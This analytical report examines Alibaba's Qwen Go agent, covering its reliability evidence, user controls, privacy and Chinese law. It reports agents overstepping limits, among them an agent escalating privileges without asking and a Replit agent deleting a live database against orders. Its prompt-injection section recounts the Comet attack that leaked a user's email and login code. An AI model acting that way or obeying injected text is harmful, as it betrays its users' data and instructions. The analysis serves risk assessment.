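A small error could make the alert wrong, though, because Shop A's total is only RMB 50 below the limit. 硬AI points out that a coupon in the buyer's account may not be valid for the item. Without the coupon, Shop A's price is RMB 4,750, which is above the limit. The price is also above the limit, at RMB 4,550, if the collector finds a dent in the old refrigerator and values it at RMB 50 instead of RMB 150. If the subsidy is a percentage, its value depends on whether the shop deducts the coupon first, since 10% of RMB 5,400 is RMB 540 but 10% of RMB 5,100 is RMB 510. Qwen Go would have to read these terms correctly from Taobao's pages, and it might not have the true trade-in value until someone came to collect the old refrigerator.

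每日经济新闻 presents the refrigerator example as one a user shared, while 硬AI lists it among the first planned uses. Neither reports that an alert arrived or that anyone bought a refrigerator, so the example describes a task, not a third success. The same is true of the car service example, in which Qwen Go was to phone the garage chain Tuhu to get a quote and make an appointment.

### How good is this evidence?

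More than half a dozen outlets reported these stories on 13 October, most within two hours that morning. Their reports add little to one another because they seem to describe the same few videos and posts, often in the same words. 财经网 and 澎湃新闻's *千问升级个人AI助理，即将推出“千问Go”* (2026) share an almost identical passage on the two payments. 快科技 and 扬子晚报's *个人专属AI助理「千问Go！」来了* (2026) both call Qwen the world's first personal AI assistant that can get things done for users, which reads like company publicity.

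Ifeng was probably not the only outlet to present briefing material as a hands-on finding. On 13 October, the 封面新闻 report carried by 网易 attributed the claim that Qwen Go could handle more errands to an unnamed briefing. A day later, in 封面新闻's *办理航班延误理赔、平台保价可以交给 AI 了* (2026), the same reporter presented nearly the same sentence as a finding from hands-on use. The second article still credits the two payments to unnamed users and adds no test result.

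The videos are probably genuine. 每日经济新闻 could see Qwen Go's actions on the screen, and the user could step in or stop it. A staged demonstration would most likely have had a successful phone call and a sum larger than RMB 70. The flight case therefore shows that Qwen Go can identify a particular flight from a vague request, recover from a failed call and get cash from a customer-service department.

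Nobody has published the number of attempts, so Qwen Go's success rate is unknown. If 200 testers had each tried one claim, 180 would have been paid at a 90% success rate and ten at 5%. Two videos of successful claims could come from either group. People post failures too, but the launch-day reports don't include any, and they leave out how long the tasks took and how often users had to help. Hands-on press tests are more informative because a tester who sets the tasks in advance has to report the ones that go wrong.

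ITBear repeated Alibaba's flight story a month later, on 12 November, in its notice about discounted Qwen Go memberships, alongside a newer case in which price alerts saved a user RMB 310 on a flight. Vista看天下 retold both on 16 November. Its version of the claim kept the four orders and four airlines but left out the vouchers and the failed call, and it still didn't name the user. Alibaba was selling memberships to the public by then, so it is a little surprising that nobody reported a second successful flight claim.

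## How reliable is Qwen Go at shopping, booking and longer errands?

Qwen Go can manage short shopping tasks on Taobao, and in November a press tester got usable results from most of a varied set of requests. There is much less evidence on bookings and almost none on errands that run for days. Alibaba does not appear to have published a completion rate (the share of attempted tasks an agent finishes as the user asked) for any of these kinds of task.

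### The 智东西 test

The 智东西 journalist got access to Qwen Go on 2 November and published the results on 网易 the next afternoon. Nearly all the tasks used Alibaba's own services, where Qwen Go probably faces the fewest obstacles.

The most impressive result came from shopping for a monitor. The tester asked in one sentence for a decent 4K monitor to use with a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer. Qwen Go searched Taobao on the cloud phone, picked out three monitors and asked the tester to choose. It then created an order but could not pay for it, and the tester found the order waiting for payment in Taobao.

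Qwen Go was sensible to ask, because the tester had not given a budget and "decent" was vague. Asking also let the tester reject an unsuitable monitor, and because the order was still unpaid, the tester could check the size and price before buying. But a task with two human checks is easier than one the agent does alone. The tester also didn't say whether the three monitors were good value, which matters more to a buyer than whether Qwen Go can place an order.

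Qwen Go also completed simpler tasks. Besides putting the board game in the cart, saving the wallpapers and writing the city-building game, it found a concert by the singer Huang Xiaoyun on Damai and marked it as one the tester wanted to see. The tester had to log in by hand because Damai does not let an agent do it. For Taobao, users can log in themselves or give Qwen Go their phone number and the verification code.

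#### The yearly review

The tester then asked for an "audit" of the past year, based on shopping and travel records in Taobao and Amap. The audit had to cover habits and interests as well as spending, name the three most surprising findings, and give joke awards, such as one for the most impulsive purchase. Every conclusion had to be based on real data. Qwen Go collected the records through the cloud phone and produced what the tester called a detailed review. It also warned that the shopping cart was "rotting" because so many of its items were no longer for sale.

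Errors in a review like this are hard to see, because the report would read just as well if Qwen Go missed 30 orders out of 400 or counted a returned coat as money spent. The tester did not describe checking the totals against the orders, but did complain that Qwen Go could draw on only a few sources of data. This also affects the conclusions. For example, if someone buys coffee beans every month from another company's shop, the report might list socks as their most repeated purchase.

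#### The concert application

The last and most ambitious task was the concert application. The tester wanted live updates, advance warning of ticket sales, and trips from Beijing planned with Amap and Fliggy. Qwen Go built the application, but with daily updates instead of live ones.

The tester had Qwen Go for only about a day before publishing, so the daily update can have run at most twice. That is too few runs to show whether it keeps working after a login expires or Damai changes its pages. A proper trial would leave the application running for several weeks, until tickets for one of the six singers went on sale, and record when the warning arrived.

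#### What the results are worth

The tester criticised the narrow range of data, the second login for Quark, delays and clumsy operation, but didn't say how long the delays were. Delays do little harm on many errands, because the cloud phone can work while the user does something else. They matter more when something may sell out or the user has to be present. If Qwen Go takes ten minutes to reach a login page, the user may have put the phone away by the time the verification code is needed.

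The tester reported that Qwen Go did six tasks as asked and completed part of the concert application. This is good evidence that it can do these things, but the test is too small to distinguish a failure rate of one in 50 from one in five. An agent that completes 80% of such tasks would get through six in a row about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), and even one that completes 61% would do so about once in 20 attempts.

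### Bookings and phone calls

The two bookings mentioned at launch, a car service and a badminton court, still have no reported outcome. Success is also harder to define for a booking than for a refund. Suppose a user wants a badminton court for two hours from 2 p.m. on Saturday, but the venue only has an hour free at 2 and another at 4. An agent that books both has made a booking, but the players have to wait an hour between sessions. Or the receptionist might agree to hold the court if the user pays a deposit by Friday, and the agent might report that everything is arranged. A fair test would have to check what happened when the players turned up.

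Many such bookings depend on someone answering a phone call. A commentary by 三易生活 (2026), *千问Go的代打电话功能，同样也面临挑战*, argues that getting an answer is the real difficulty for Qwen Go's calling feature, because people in China associate unknown numbers with sales calls and fraud. It reports that mobile users missed 68% of calls from strangers in 2025, and that those aged 25 to 40 missed 76%. The commentary doesn't name the survey, so these numbers are only a rough indication.

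Three attempts would get through 69% of the time if each had an independent 32% chance of an answer, but the real rate is probably lower because someone who ignored an unknown number at noon will probably ignore it again at one. The answer rate also likely varies a lot with who Qwen Go is calling. Restaurants and hotels want calls from strangers because they get customers that way. A courier in traffic or a landlord may not pick up, and 三易生活 considers calls to such people especially useful because the user often has no other way to reach them.

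Some people who answer may hang up. According to 可, Qwen Go tells them during the call that it is an AI assistant, but automated sales calls use AI voices too, and a busy person may not wait to find out which kind of call it is. The announcement that opened the feature to everyone included no figures for answered calls or completed bookings.

### The RMB 310 flight saving

Tracking prices is a natural job for an assistant that runs continuously. In the one reported success, a user saved RMB 310 on a flight, but ITBear科技资讯 did not name the user, the route or the original fare.

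This anecdote comes from a promotion, but it is plausible, because air fares change often and a program that checks them regularly will sometimes find a lower price. How much Qwen Go saved the traveller depends on what they would have done without it. They saved the full RMB 310 if they would otherwise have bought at the first price, but they might have found the cheaper ticket anyway if they check fares every evening.

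Stories like this also leave out missed alerts. Users notice a failed purchase because there is no order, but when no alert arrives, they can't tell whether monitoring failed or the price stayed the same. If a fare drops while Qwen Go is stuck on a login page, the user may never find out. To measure how often this happens, a tester would have to record fares separately for a few weeks and count how many price cuts led to an alert in time to buy.

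### Why long errands fail more often

An errand usually needs every one of its steps to go right. If each step succeeds with probability p, and no error is repaired, an errand of n steps succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

At 98% per step, 20 steps succeed together only 67% of the time. The table gives the results for other lengths and success rates.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
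|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

Small improvements in each step therefore make long errands much more likely to succeed. Raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% halves the errors and raises the success rate of a 50-step errand from 36% to 61%. For a 20-step errand to work 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.74% of the time, or roughly one error in 390 steps. At 98% per step and without repairs, a run as long as Qwen-UI-Agent's 27-step café search would succeed 58% of the time.

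The 新立场NewPosition commentary from launch day makes the same point about accumulating risk, and adds that many failures have causes outside the model. An errand that worked last week can fail because a website changes its layout, the connection drops, a login expires or a platform withdraws a permission.

#### How repairs change the result

Without repairs, the calculation is too pessimistic, because an agent that looks at the screen after every action can notice that something went wrong. Let d be the chance that it notices an error and r the chance that it then manages to fix it. The effective success rate of a step becomes

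q = p + (1 − p) × d × r

Suppose p is 98%, and the agent notices 90% of its errors and fixes 90% of those. Then q = 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9962, and a 20-step errand succeeds 93% of the time instead of 67%. Halving the number of errors would give a smaller gain. Qwen Go is capable of this kind of recovery. In the flight claim, it wrote to customer service after the phone call failed.

Some mistakes can't be repaired, however. An agent can remove the wrong board game from a cart, but it can't take back its acceptance of a voucher once customer service has closed the case. If five of the 20 steps are final and each still succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of completing the errand drops from 93% to 85%. Phone calls consist largely of such steps. Shopping has few before payment, which helps explain why an unpaid order was fairly safe to test.

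More checking helps only if the checks are accurate, because an agent can also "repair" something that was right. For example, it may doubt that an item went into the cart and add it again. If the agent from the earlier example spoils one correct step in a hundred this way without noticing, a 20-step errand succeeds 76% of the time, which removes most of the benefit of its repairs.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that all steps are equally hard, which is never quite true. A 20-step errand may depend almost entirely on two difficult steps, such as finding a buried refund form and persuading an employee, because the other 18 are trivial. An early misunderstanding can also make later steps useless. For example, if Qwen Go picks the wrong flight at the start of a claim, it can carry out every later step correctly and still claim for a flight that was on time.

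### Would it work again tomorrow?

A person who delegates an errand every week needs to know whether the assistant will complete it each time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks in a test. It is much stricter than the more common pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

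An average completion rate doesn't show whether an agent fails unpredictably or always on the same kinds of errand. For example, two agents could both have a completion rate of 80%. The first succeeds 80% of the time at every kind of errand, so its chance of doing any given errand correctly eight times in a row (its pass^8) is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The second always succeeds at four kinds of errand out of five and always fails at the fifth, so its pass^8 is 80%. The second agent's users will soon learn which errands to do themselves, while the first agent's users have to check everything.

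In practice, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k for that task as

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%.

The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test that 新立场NewPosition cites as a reason for caution about Qwen Go. It simulates conversations with customers in settings such as a shop and an airline. The agent can look up and change records, must follow the company's rules, and passes if the final records are correct. In the original experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

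GPT-4o is an old model and current agents are far better, so those scores are a poor guide to Qwen Go's level. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly is the more lasting finding. The agent in τ-bench also has a different job from Qwen Go. It works for the airline and applies the rules, while Qwen Go works for the passenger and has to find out what the rules are, often from someone who doesn't want to pay.

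For phone use, the closest measurement is the 92.2% that Qwen-UI-Agent, which may not be the model in Qwen Go, scored on Alibaba's own test of everyday tasks. With that average, its pass^8, the share of tasks completed in all eight of eight attempts, could be anywhere from 52%, if every task is equally likely to fail, to 92.2%, if the same few tasks fail every time. On the long computer tasks in OSWorld-v2, the same model fully completed only 13.9%. Those tasks differ from the phone tasks in more than length, but the drop is so large that a good score on short errands is no reason to assume similar success on long ones.

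Qwen Go's reliability can also change from week to week. On 11 November, eight days after the 智东西 test, Alibaba added a preview of Qwen4-Max to the Qwen app. *实测千问4预览版* (三北, 2026) tested it in Qwen Go the same day. The model mostly understood instructions and searched accurately. In more complex jobs, parts of its output were inconsistent with each other. For example, subtitles did not match the video. An animation of a pelican on a bicycle had working pedals and wheels, but the road markings moved in the wrong direction.

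These were creative and programming tasks, so they don't show whether Qwen Go had become better at errands. A stronger model would probably help it plan and notice mistakes, but wouldn't help with Damai's login rule or a courier who doesn't answer the phone.

### The figures Alibaba could publish

Alibaba must know roughly how often Qwen Go succeeds, since the cloud devices run on its own servers. 新立场NewPosition suggested in October that the most valuable figures would be completion rate, average time per task, how often the assistant recovers from a failure, how often a person has to step in, and the number of abnormal operations. It considered these more informative than the total money saved for users.

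A completion rate for Qwen Go would need to specify whether errands finished with the user's help count. If Qwen Go finished 700 of 1,000 errands alone and another 200 after the user logged in or corrected something, the rate would be 90% with those 200 included and 70% without them. The lower figure is closer to what people expect when they hand over an errand and close the app. The rate would also depend on the mix of errands, because thousands of easy cart additions could hide a poor record on flight claims. Separate figures for shopping, refunds, bookings and phone calls would avoid that.

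Outsiders could learn a good deal about Qwen Go's reliability without Alibaba's data. A tester could choose 20 errands in advance, run each one five times on different days, and record the time taken, the number of interventions and the result. Those 100 runs would be enough to distinguish a 60% completion rate from a 90% one, and repeating each errand would show which ones a user could safely stop checking.

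## What does the user control, and what can go wrong?

Users choose which accounts Qwen Go can enter, can interrupt it while it works on a cloud device, and pay for orders themselves. These controls protect users' money fairly well, but they do less to protect personal data or to stop the assistant from agreeing to something the user would have refused. Under Chinese law, the user will usually have to honour what the assistant agreed to.

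### From login to payment

The user has to give Qwen Go access to an app before it can do an errand there. Alibaba does not seem to have explained whether this access covers one task or lasts until the user withdraws it.

A login also usually gives broader access than a service interface, which can offer a narrow permission such as reading past orders but not changing them. Once the cloud phone is logged in to Taobao, Qwen Go can reach almost everything the user could reach there, including saved addresses and old chats with sellers. Someone who only wants a list of last year's purchases still has to give Qwen Go access to the whole account and rely on the assistant's training and Alibaba's rules to limit it to that list.

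Sending Qwen Go the verification code for Taobao is quicker than logging in by hand, but it gets people used to sharing codes that fraudsters also ask for. Manual login, the only kind Damai accepts, keeps the code out of the conversation. The two methods otherwise differ little, because both leave the cloud phone logged in and whatever the user types on it passes through Alibaba's servers.

While Qwen Go works, the user can follow its steps on the screen and step in or stop it at any time, as 每日经济新闻 observed in demonstration footage of a case shared by a user with test access. The user can take over the cloud phone to correct a visible mistake, such as the wrong date on a booking form, but this won't reveal an order that the assistant overlooked. Few people will watch a long errand from start to finish, since they use the assistant so they can do something else. Stopping it also can't recall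 a message already sent to customer service.

The November tester on 网易 saw risk warnings when an operation came close to the user's money. The article attributes them to "the platform", which could mean Taobao or Qwen, and doesn't explain what triggers them.

Qwen Go leaves payment to the user, as it did with the monitor. This is probably the most useful control, because the buyer can catch a mistake the assistant missed. If something is still wrong when the parcel arrives, Article 25 of China's consumer protection law lets people return most online purchases within seven days without giving a reason. Exceptions include custom-made and perishable goods.

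But Qwen Go could cost the user money without ever showing a payment page, for example by accepting a voucher instead of cash or cancelling a ticket that carries a cancellation fee.

### Safeguards for phone calls

A phone call doesn't end with an order page that the user can check. 可 reported that Alibaba announced different safeguards when it opened the calling feature to everyone on 25 November. The user has to authorise the call, the assistant tells the other person that it is an AI, and a screening system blocks risky requests.

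Authorisation keeps Qwen Go from ringing someone the user never meant to contact. But users give it before the call, so it can't cover what the other person proposes. Suppose a user wants a private room for eight on Friday, and the restaurant offers one with a minimum spend of RMB 2,000. The user has approved the call but not the minimum spend. A cautious assistant would promise to check with the user and ring back, while one that prioritised completing the booking would accept. Users can lower the risk by including limits in the request, such as the latest acceptable time and the largest deposit they will pay.

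The disclosure mainly protects the person who answers. Not all other companies provide it. 何子尧 (2026), in *AI替人打电话订座成为现实，到底靠不靠谱？*, tested two calling assistants in early December, one from a large company and one from a start-up. The article doesn't name them, and neither fits Alibaba's description of Qwen Go. Both called restaurants without saying they were AI, and the large company's customer service confirmed that its product had no such notice.

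One user who tried a different assistant told 何 that a restaurant hung up as soon as the assistant said it was an AI. That was only one call, but it shows why a company might be tempted to leave out the notice that an AI is calling. No journalist seems to have checked whether Qwen Go gives the notice every time.

Alibaba has not explained which requests count as risky. In 何's test, the large company's product called only businesses and would not ring the reporter's friend, while the start-up's product would call private numbers. Qwen Go probably can't limit its calls to businesses, because one of Alibaba's own examples is ringing a courier about a delivery. It therefore has to judge the purpose of a call, which is harder. The request "Ask her whether she'll be home tonight" could come from a friend with a parcel or from a stalker. Screening should stop openly abusive requests, but it will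 probably let some carefully worded ones through.

### What the cloud devices store

A cloud phone that runs errands will probably hold logins, copies of order pages and perhaps screenshots of the assistant's work. Alibaba does not appear to have published a privacy policy for Qwen Go that covers how long it keeps this data, or whether deleting a conversation also logs the cloud phone out of Taobao. The app may show terms to people when they join.

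The closest public documents are older or cover other products. Alibaba's *使用政策* (2025), the usage policy for Qwen, took effect on 13 December 2025, ten months before Qwen Go appeared. Alibaba Cloud's *无影云手机隐私政策* (2024) is the privacy policy for Wuying, a separate cloud phone service. Under that policy, Alibaba Cloud asks for consent to optional features and the use of sensitive data separately from acceptance of the general terms. There is no sign that the policy applies to Qwen Go, though the same arrangement would be sensible there.

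China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives Qwen Go users some control over their data. Before collecting personal data, a company must tell people how long it will keep the data (Article 17), and that period must be the shortest necessary for the purpose (Article 19). People can withdraw their consent (Article 15), and the company must then delete the data unless another law requires it to keep them (Article 47). A Qwen Go user can therefore ask Alibaba how long it will keep their data and ask it to delete them.

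The user can also take over the cloud phone after an errand and log out of each app, without needing a reply from Alibaba. Many apps list the devices logged in to an account and let the owner remove one.

### How errands go wrong

Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026), which China's internet regulator republished, names privacy leaks, overstepped permissions and loss of control as risks that hold back the use of AI agents. A more ordinary problem is that the assistant misunderstands what its user wants.

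#### Misread instructions

何 asked the start-up's assistant to find out how busy a popular Nanjing restaurant would be the next evening and whether it gave out queue numbers. An employee there asked how many people were coming and offered to hold a table. The assistant ignored the offer and repeated its question about queue numbers. Someone who asks about queues almost certainly wants a table, but the assistant followed only the wording of the request.

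The same article describes a diner whose AI app showed a reserved table and a check-in code. The restaurant had no record of the booking, and an employee suggested that the diner take it up with the AI. 何 gives no date or product, so the story is weak evidence of how often such errors happen, but it does illustrate why a booking confirmation should come from the restaurant, not the assistant.

Qwen Go can prevent some misunderstandings by asking the user before it acts, as it did when it offered the tester three monitors to choose from. But this only helps when it detects that a request is unclear. If it takes "next Friday" to mean this Friday, it may book without asking, and the user has to notice the wrong date in the result. Mistakes like this are easy to spot in a single booking but much harder to spot in a review of a year's spending.

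#### Actions beyond what the user authorised

An assistant can understand a request and still do more than it should. The China Industrial Internet Research Institute included this in a list of ten risks from agents on 6 November, according to 人民网 (People's Daily Online) in *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026). The institute described agents that meet an obstacle, find a login or permission with higher privileges, and carry on without asking. This leaves no record of approval and can lead to a dangerous operation such as a deletion.

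In July 2025, a programming agent from the American company Replit deleted a live business database, even though its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. There is no public report of Qwen Go doing anything similar.

Everyday instructions have gaps. Yicai's legal commentary *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026) uses this request as its example of a clear authorisation: look up flights from Beijing to Hangzhou for the next morning and book a window seat. If only aisle seats are left, or the window seat costs RMB 80 extra, an assistant that books anyway may be showing initiative or overstepping, depending on the user. The commentary also warns that a single blanket authorisation may not match what a later task involves, which makes disputes hard to settle.

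Leaving payment to the user is a good safeguard against wrong bookings, because the user can decline to pay for an unwanted aisle seat. It doesn't prevent actions that need no payment, such as changing the default delivery address in a logged-in account. Limiting which apps are logged in on the cloud phone helps with those. If an errand needs only Taobao, the user has no reason to leave Amap logged in.

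#### Prompt injection

Prompt injection uses text in a page or message that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user. A language model receives the user's request and the content of the screen in one input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which words to obey. It may therefore follow instructions that a human buyer would ignore, such as a line in a product description addressed to AI assistants.

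The browser company Brave demonstrated the danger in August 2025 on Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the AI company Perplexity. The user asked only for a summary of a page on the forum Reddit, but hidden text in a comment led the assistant to fetch the user's email address and a one-time login code and post both in a reply.

Defences have improved since. When Anthropic tested its own browser agent that August, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% of the time with them. In November 2025, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model and cautioned that this was still a meaningful risk. Alibaba does not seem to have published a comparable figure for Qwen Go, and Anthropic's results don't show how well Qwen Go resists attacks.

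Qwen Go often reads text from people whose interests differ from the user's. In a refund dispute, the other side writes directly to the assistant, and some shops already resent customers who bargain with AI. A shop might simply write a sentence asking all AI assistants to accept the voucher. The short list of apps on the cloud phone reduces exposure to such text, but the cloud computer has Chrome, which can open any web page.

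Leaving payment to the user limits the damage from an attack meant to cause a purchase. The best protection against an attack meant to steal information is to limit what the assistant can access. An assistant that is logged in to a shop but not to the user's files can't be tricked into sending those files. It may also help if the user is watching the screen when the assistant suddenly opens an unrelated page.

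#### Exposure of account data

Personal data can also leak without an attacker. Phone agents from several leading AI companies tend to fill in optional personal details that a task does not need. For example, an agent booking a badminton court may enter the user's date of birth because it has that information, even though a person would often leave the field blank.

My Apps creates another way to disclose personal information, because its applications can use personal records and users can share those applications. A shared album of old concert tickets shows friends where its owner was on certain evenings, and an application that keeps updating might add next month's concert as well. IT之家 reported that Alibaba asks for consent before My Apps uses such data, but the application doesn't exist yet at that point, so the user can't know exactly what it will display. Checking the finished application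 before sharing it is more useful than the consent screen, and checking again after an update would be better still.

### How often should the assistant ask?

More confirmations would prevent some of these mistakes, but each one gives the user back some of the work they wanted to hand over. If Qwen Go asked before every step of a 20-step errand, most people would be quicker doing it themselves. They would probably also stop reading the questions.

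The best figures on how people respond to such requests come from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. Careful users would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were reasonable, so the figure does not prove carelessness. But someone who has just accepted 13 harmless requests in a row is unlikely to read the fourteenth closely.

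Anthropic also found that new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which people interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when it went wrong.

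Qwen Go's takeover function suits that style of supervision, but mistakes in errands can be harder to catch and reverse than mistakes in code. A programmer is usually at the computer and can often restore an earlier version of the code. A person who has asked for a refund may be on the underground, and can't take back what the assistant has already told customer service. For errands, it makes more sense for the assistant to ask rarely, but always before a step that can't be undone.

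Qwen Go could protect users less by asking them about more steps. In an invented example, an errand has 20 steps, two of which are final (accepting an offer and submitting a form). If Qwen Go asks only about those two, the user might catch 80% of the mistakes in them. If it asks about all 20, the user might skim and catch only 30% of those same mistakes. The percentages are guesses, but users would very likely pay less attention if asked about every step.

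An assistant can also be too cautious. 三易生活 argues that Chinese companies have restricted their personal agents so much that many people can't see how they differ from ordinary chatbots. It also expects most users to be wary of delegating tasks like refunds and bookings, because they fear the AI will distort their wishes. If both observations are right, having the assistant ask fewer questions will make it more useful only once people trust it, and Alibaba could earn that trust faster by showing how often the assistant gets things right.

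### Which Chinese rules apply?

As of December 2026, general laws on data, contracts and consumer rights protect Qwen Go users more than anything China has issued specifically on AI agents.

The Personal Information Protection Law sets stricter rules for sensitive data, which under Article 28 includes financial accounts and records of a person's movements. Companies may use such data only for a specific purpose and when they really need it, and if they rely on consent, Article 29 requires them to get it separately. The yearly review in the November test used travel records from Amap, so a general "I agree" at registration would probably not have been enough. If a company's handling of personal data causes harm, Article 69 makes the company liable unless it can prove it was not at fault. This helps users, who could hardly prove what happened inside a cloud phone.

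The relevant rules for calls are the measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, and an earlier regulation on synthetic media. 何 cites both as requiring a clear label on synthetic human speech. The measures allow an audible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. This suits recordings better than conversations, since a notice at the end of a call is of little use to someone who has already been talking to a machine. Qwen Go reportedly identifies itself during the call, which fits the rules, especially if it does so at the start.

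The Chinese government's main document on AI agents dates from May 2026. The internet regulator, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued it jointly, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In the newsletter Sinocism's translation, it defines agents as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", which clearly covers Qwen Go. But it is a policy paper that sets a direction for ministries and industry, and it gives individual users nothing to enforce in court.

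Several later texts bear on Qwen Go only partly:

- The national committee for information-security standards issued guidelines on 1 July for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). They would concern Alibaba more than its customers.
- A series of national standards, GB/Z 185—2026, gives agents identity codes and credentials so that they can recognise one another, as 祝嫣然 (2026) explains in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*. The letters GB/Z mark technical guidance that companies may follow voluntarily. It matters little when Qwen Go is tapping through screens designed for people.
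- On 6 November, the industry ministry tightened the approval of phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent already installed. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reported that the notice covers permissions, data security and how agents carry out tasks. Qwen Go comes inside an app and mostly runs in the cloud, so the notice probably does not reach it unless a manufacturer preinstalls it.

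Alibaba was also among the 20 initiators of a self-discipline pact on agents, along with Huawei, Tencent, its own affiliate Ant and others, according to 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily) in *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). The non-binding pact, made public on 4 November, covers trust between systems, interoperability, security and users' rights. DoNews's *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026) proposes judging it by whether users can tell what they have authorised, whether companies keep the important records, and whether someone can find and stop a task that goes wrong. Qwen Go's stop button meets part of the last test, but Alibaba has published too little to judge whether it meets the other two.

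China's new five-year plan for information technology calls for better assessment and registration of AI agents, according to *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (赵精武, 2026). Stricter rules may follow, but the plan adds no new duty for Qwen Go until regulators turn it into detailed requirements.

### Who is bound, and who pays for a mistake?

An order that Qwen Go places on Taobao will normally bind the user. Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law makes a contract formed through an automated information system binding on the party using the system. Lawmakers adopted this in 2018 with simpler software in mind, but the wording fits an AI assistant well. The seller does not have to find out whether a person or a program placed the order.

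The law is less clear-cut when the assistant agrees to something over the phone. The Yicai commentary compares the assistant to a human representative under the Civil Code, whose authorized acts bind the person they represent. Zhuang, a lawyer whom 何 interviewed, rejects this comparison because an AI is not a legal person and so can't be anyone's representative. Zhuang sees the assistant as a tool for passing on messages, like a text or an email. On both views, what the assistant agrees to on the phone counts as the user's own agreement.

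The views differ when the assistant gets something wrong. Suppose the user in the private room example had set a limit of RMB 1,000, but Qwen Go accepted the minimum spend of RMB 2,000. If the assistant is like a representative, it exceeded its authority, and the user is not bound unless the restaurant had good reason to believe the assistant was allowed to agree. The restaurant might well have had good reason, since the user authorised the call, though being told it was talking to an AI could weaken its case a little.

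If the assistant is more like a messenger, the agreement stands until the user has it cancelled. The Supreme People's Court says that a message passed on wrongly by a third party can count as a serious misunderstanding. The user would then have 90 days after learning of the mistake to ask a court or an arbitrator to cancel the agreement, but a court would first have to accept that an AI counts as a third party for this purpose. Hardly anyone would do this over a dinner booking. The user should instead call the restaurant as soon as the summary of the call arrives, while the room is still easy to give to someone else.

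Recovering a loss from Alibaba would be difficult too. The Qwen usage policy makes users responsible for any judgement they base on the output and for anything they then do. This wording fits Qwen Go less well than a chatbot that only gives advice, because Qwen Go can press the wrong button without the user having acted on any output. Newer terms inside the app may cover such mistakes.

The user agreement for the large company's assistant in 何's test limits the company's liability to the fees the user has paid, which would be nothing for a free service. Zhuang doubts that such terms release a company completely, and thinks a company that failed to pass on a message accurately might be in breach of contract. In Zhuang's view, a warning to check the result could reduce the company's responsibility, but the company also has to explain clearly what the AI can't do. Article 506 of the Civil Code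 partly supports this position, since it doesn't let a contract exclude liability for property damage that one side causes deliberately or through gross negligence.

For small losses, such as those caused by a misheard booking time, the user's best protection is a record of what they asked for and what the assistant did. They can keep the original request, save the call summary and take a screenshot of the order before paying. These records also give customer service evidence to use in a dispute.

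## Can Qwen Go work in apps that Alibaba does not own?

Nobody has yet publicly shown Qwen Go completing an errand in an app that clearly belongs to another company. It may have done so in the October flight claim, but reports don't name the booking platform. A GUI agent can in principle operate anyone's app, but the owner can refuse it. The owners of 155 apps, including Alibaba, have already refused a similar assistant from ByteDance.

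### The apps Qwen Go is known to operate

The table combines the launch-day reports with the November press test.

| App or service | Owner | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao | Alibaba | Qwen Go claimed a refund, filled a cart and created an unpaid order |
| Damai | Alibaba | It found a concert and marked it for the user |
| Amap | Alibaba | It read travel records for the yearly review |
| Quark | Alibaba | It saved files to online storage |
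| Chrome | Google | Installed on the cloud computer |
| VS Code | Microsoft | Installed on the cloud computer |
| Flight-booking platform | Unknown | It identified a late flight and obtained RMB 70 |

IT之家 named the same four Alibaba services in October as sources of personal data for My Apps, but its list ended with "and others", which may include Fliggy. The November tester asked Qwen Go to plan trips with Fliggy but didn't report whether Qwen Go opened it.

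Chrome and VS Code are tools, and Google and Microsoft have little reason to object to an agent using them. Chrome matters more because it can open the websites of competing shops such as JD.com. JD.com's defences may stop Qwen Go from logging in and ordering there, but no published test shows whether they do.

Phone calls largely avoid the problem. A restaurant doesn't need to have any agreement with Alibaba for Qwen Go to ring it.

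#### Who owned the flight-booking platform?

每日经济新闻 doesn't name the app, calling it only "the ticket-booking platform". The user's four orders were with four airlines, so it was probably a general travel agency's app rather than China Eastern's own. Both Alibaba's Fliggy and its competitor Ctrip fit that description.

The money arrived in Alipay, which is weak evidence that the platform was Fliggy, since many unrelated companies also pay through Alipay. But the same reports named Taobao in the refund story, so it's odd that they didn't name the platform here if Alibaba owns it too. The published evidence doesn't show which platform it was. If it was Ctrip, the flight claim is the best evidence so far that Qwen Go can work in apps that Alibaba does not own.

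### What "authorised platforms" means

The phrase "authorised platforms" (各类授权平台), which Chen used on launch day, does not specify who authorises them. If the user's permission is enough, Qwen Go may enter any app where the user has an account, but it may enter far fewer if the app's owner must also agree. Alibaba does not seem to have clarified this.

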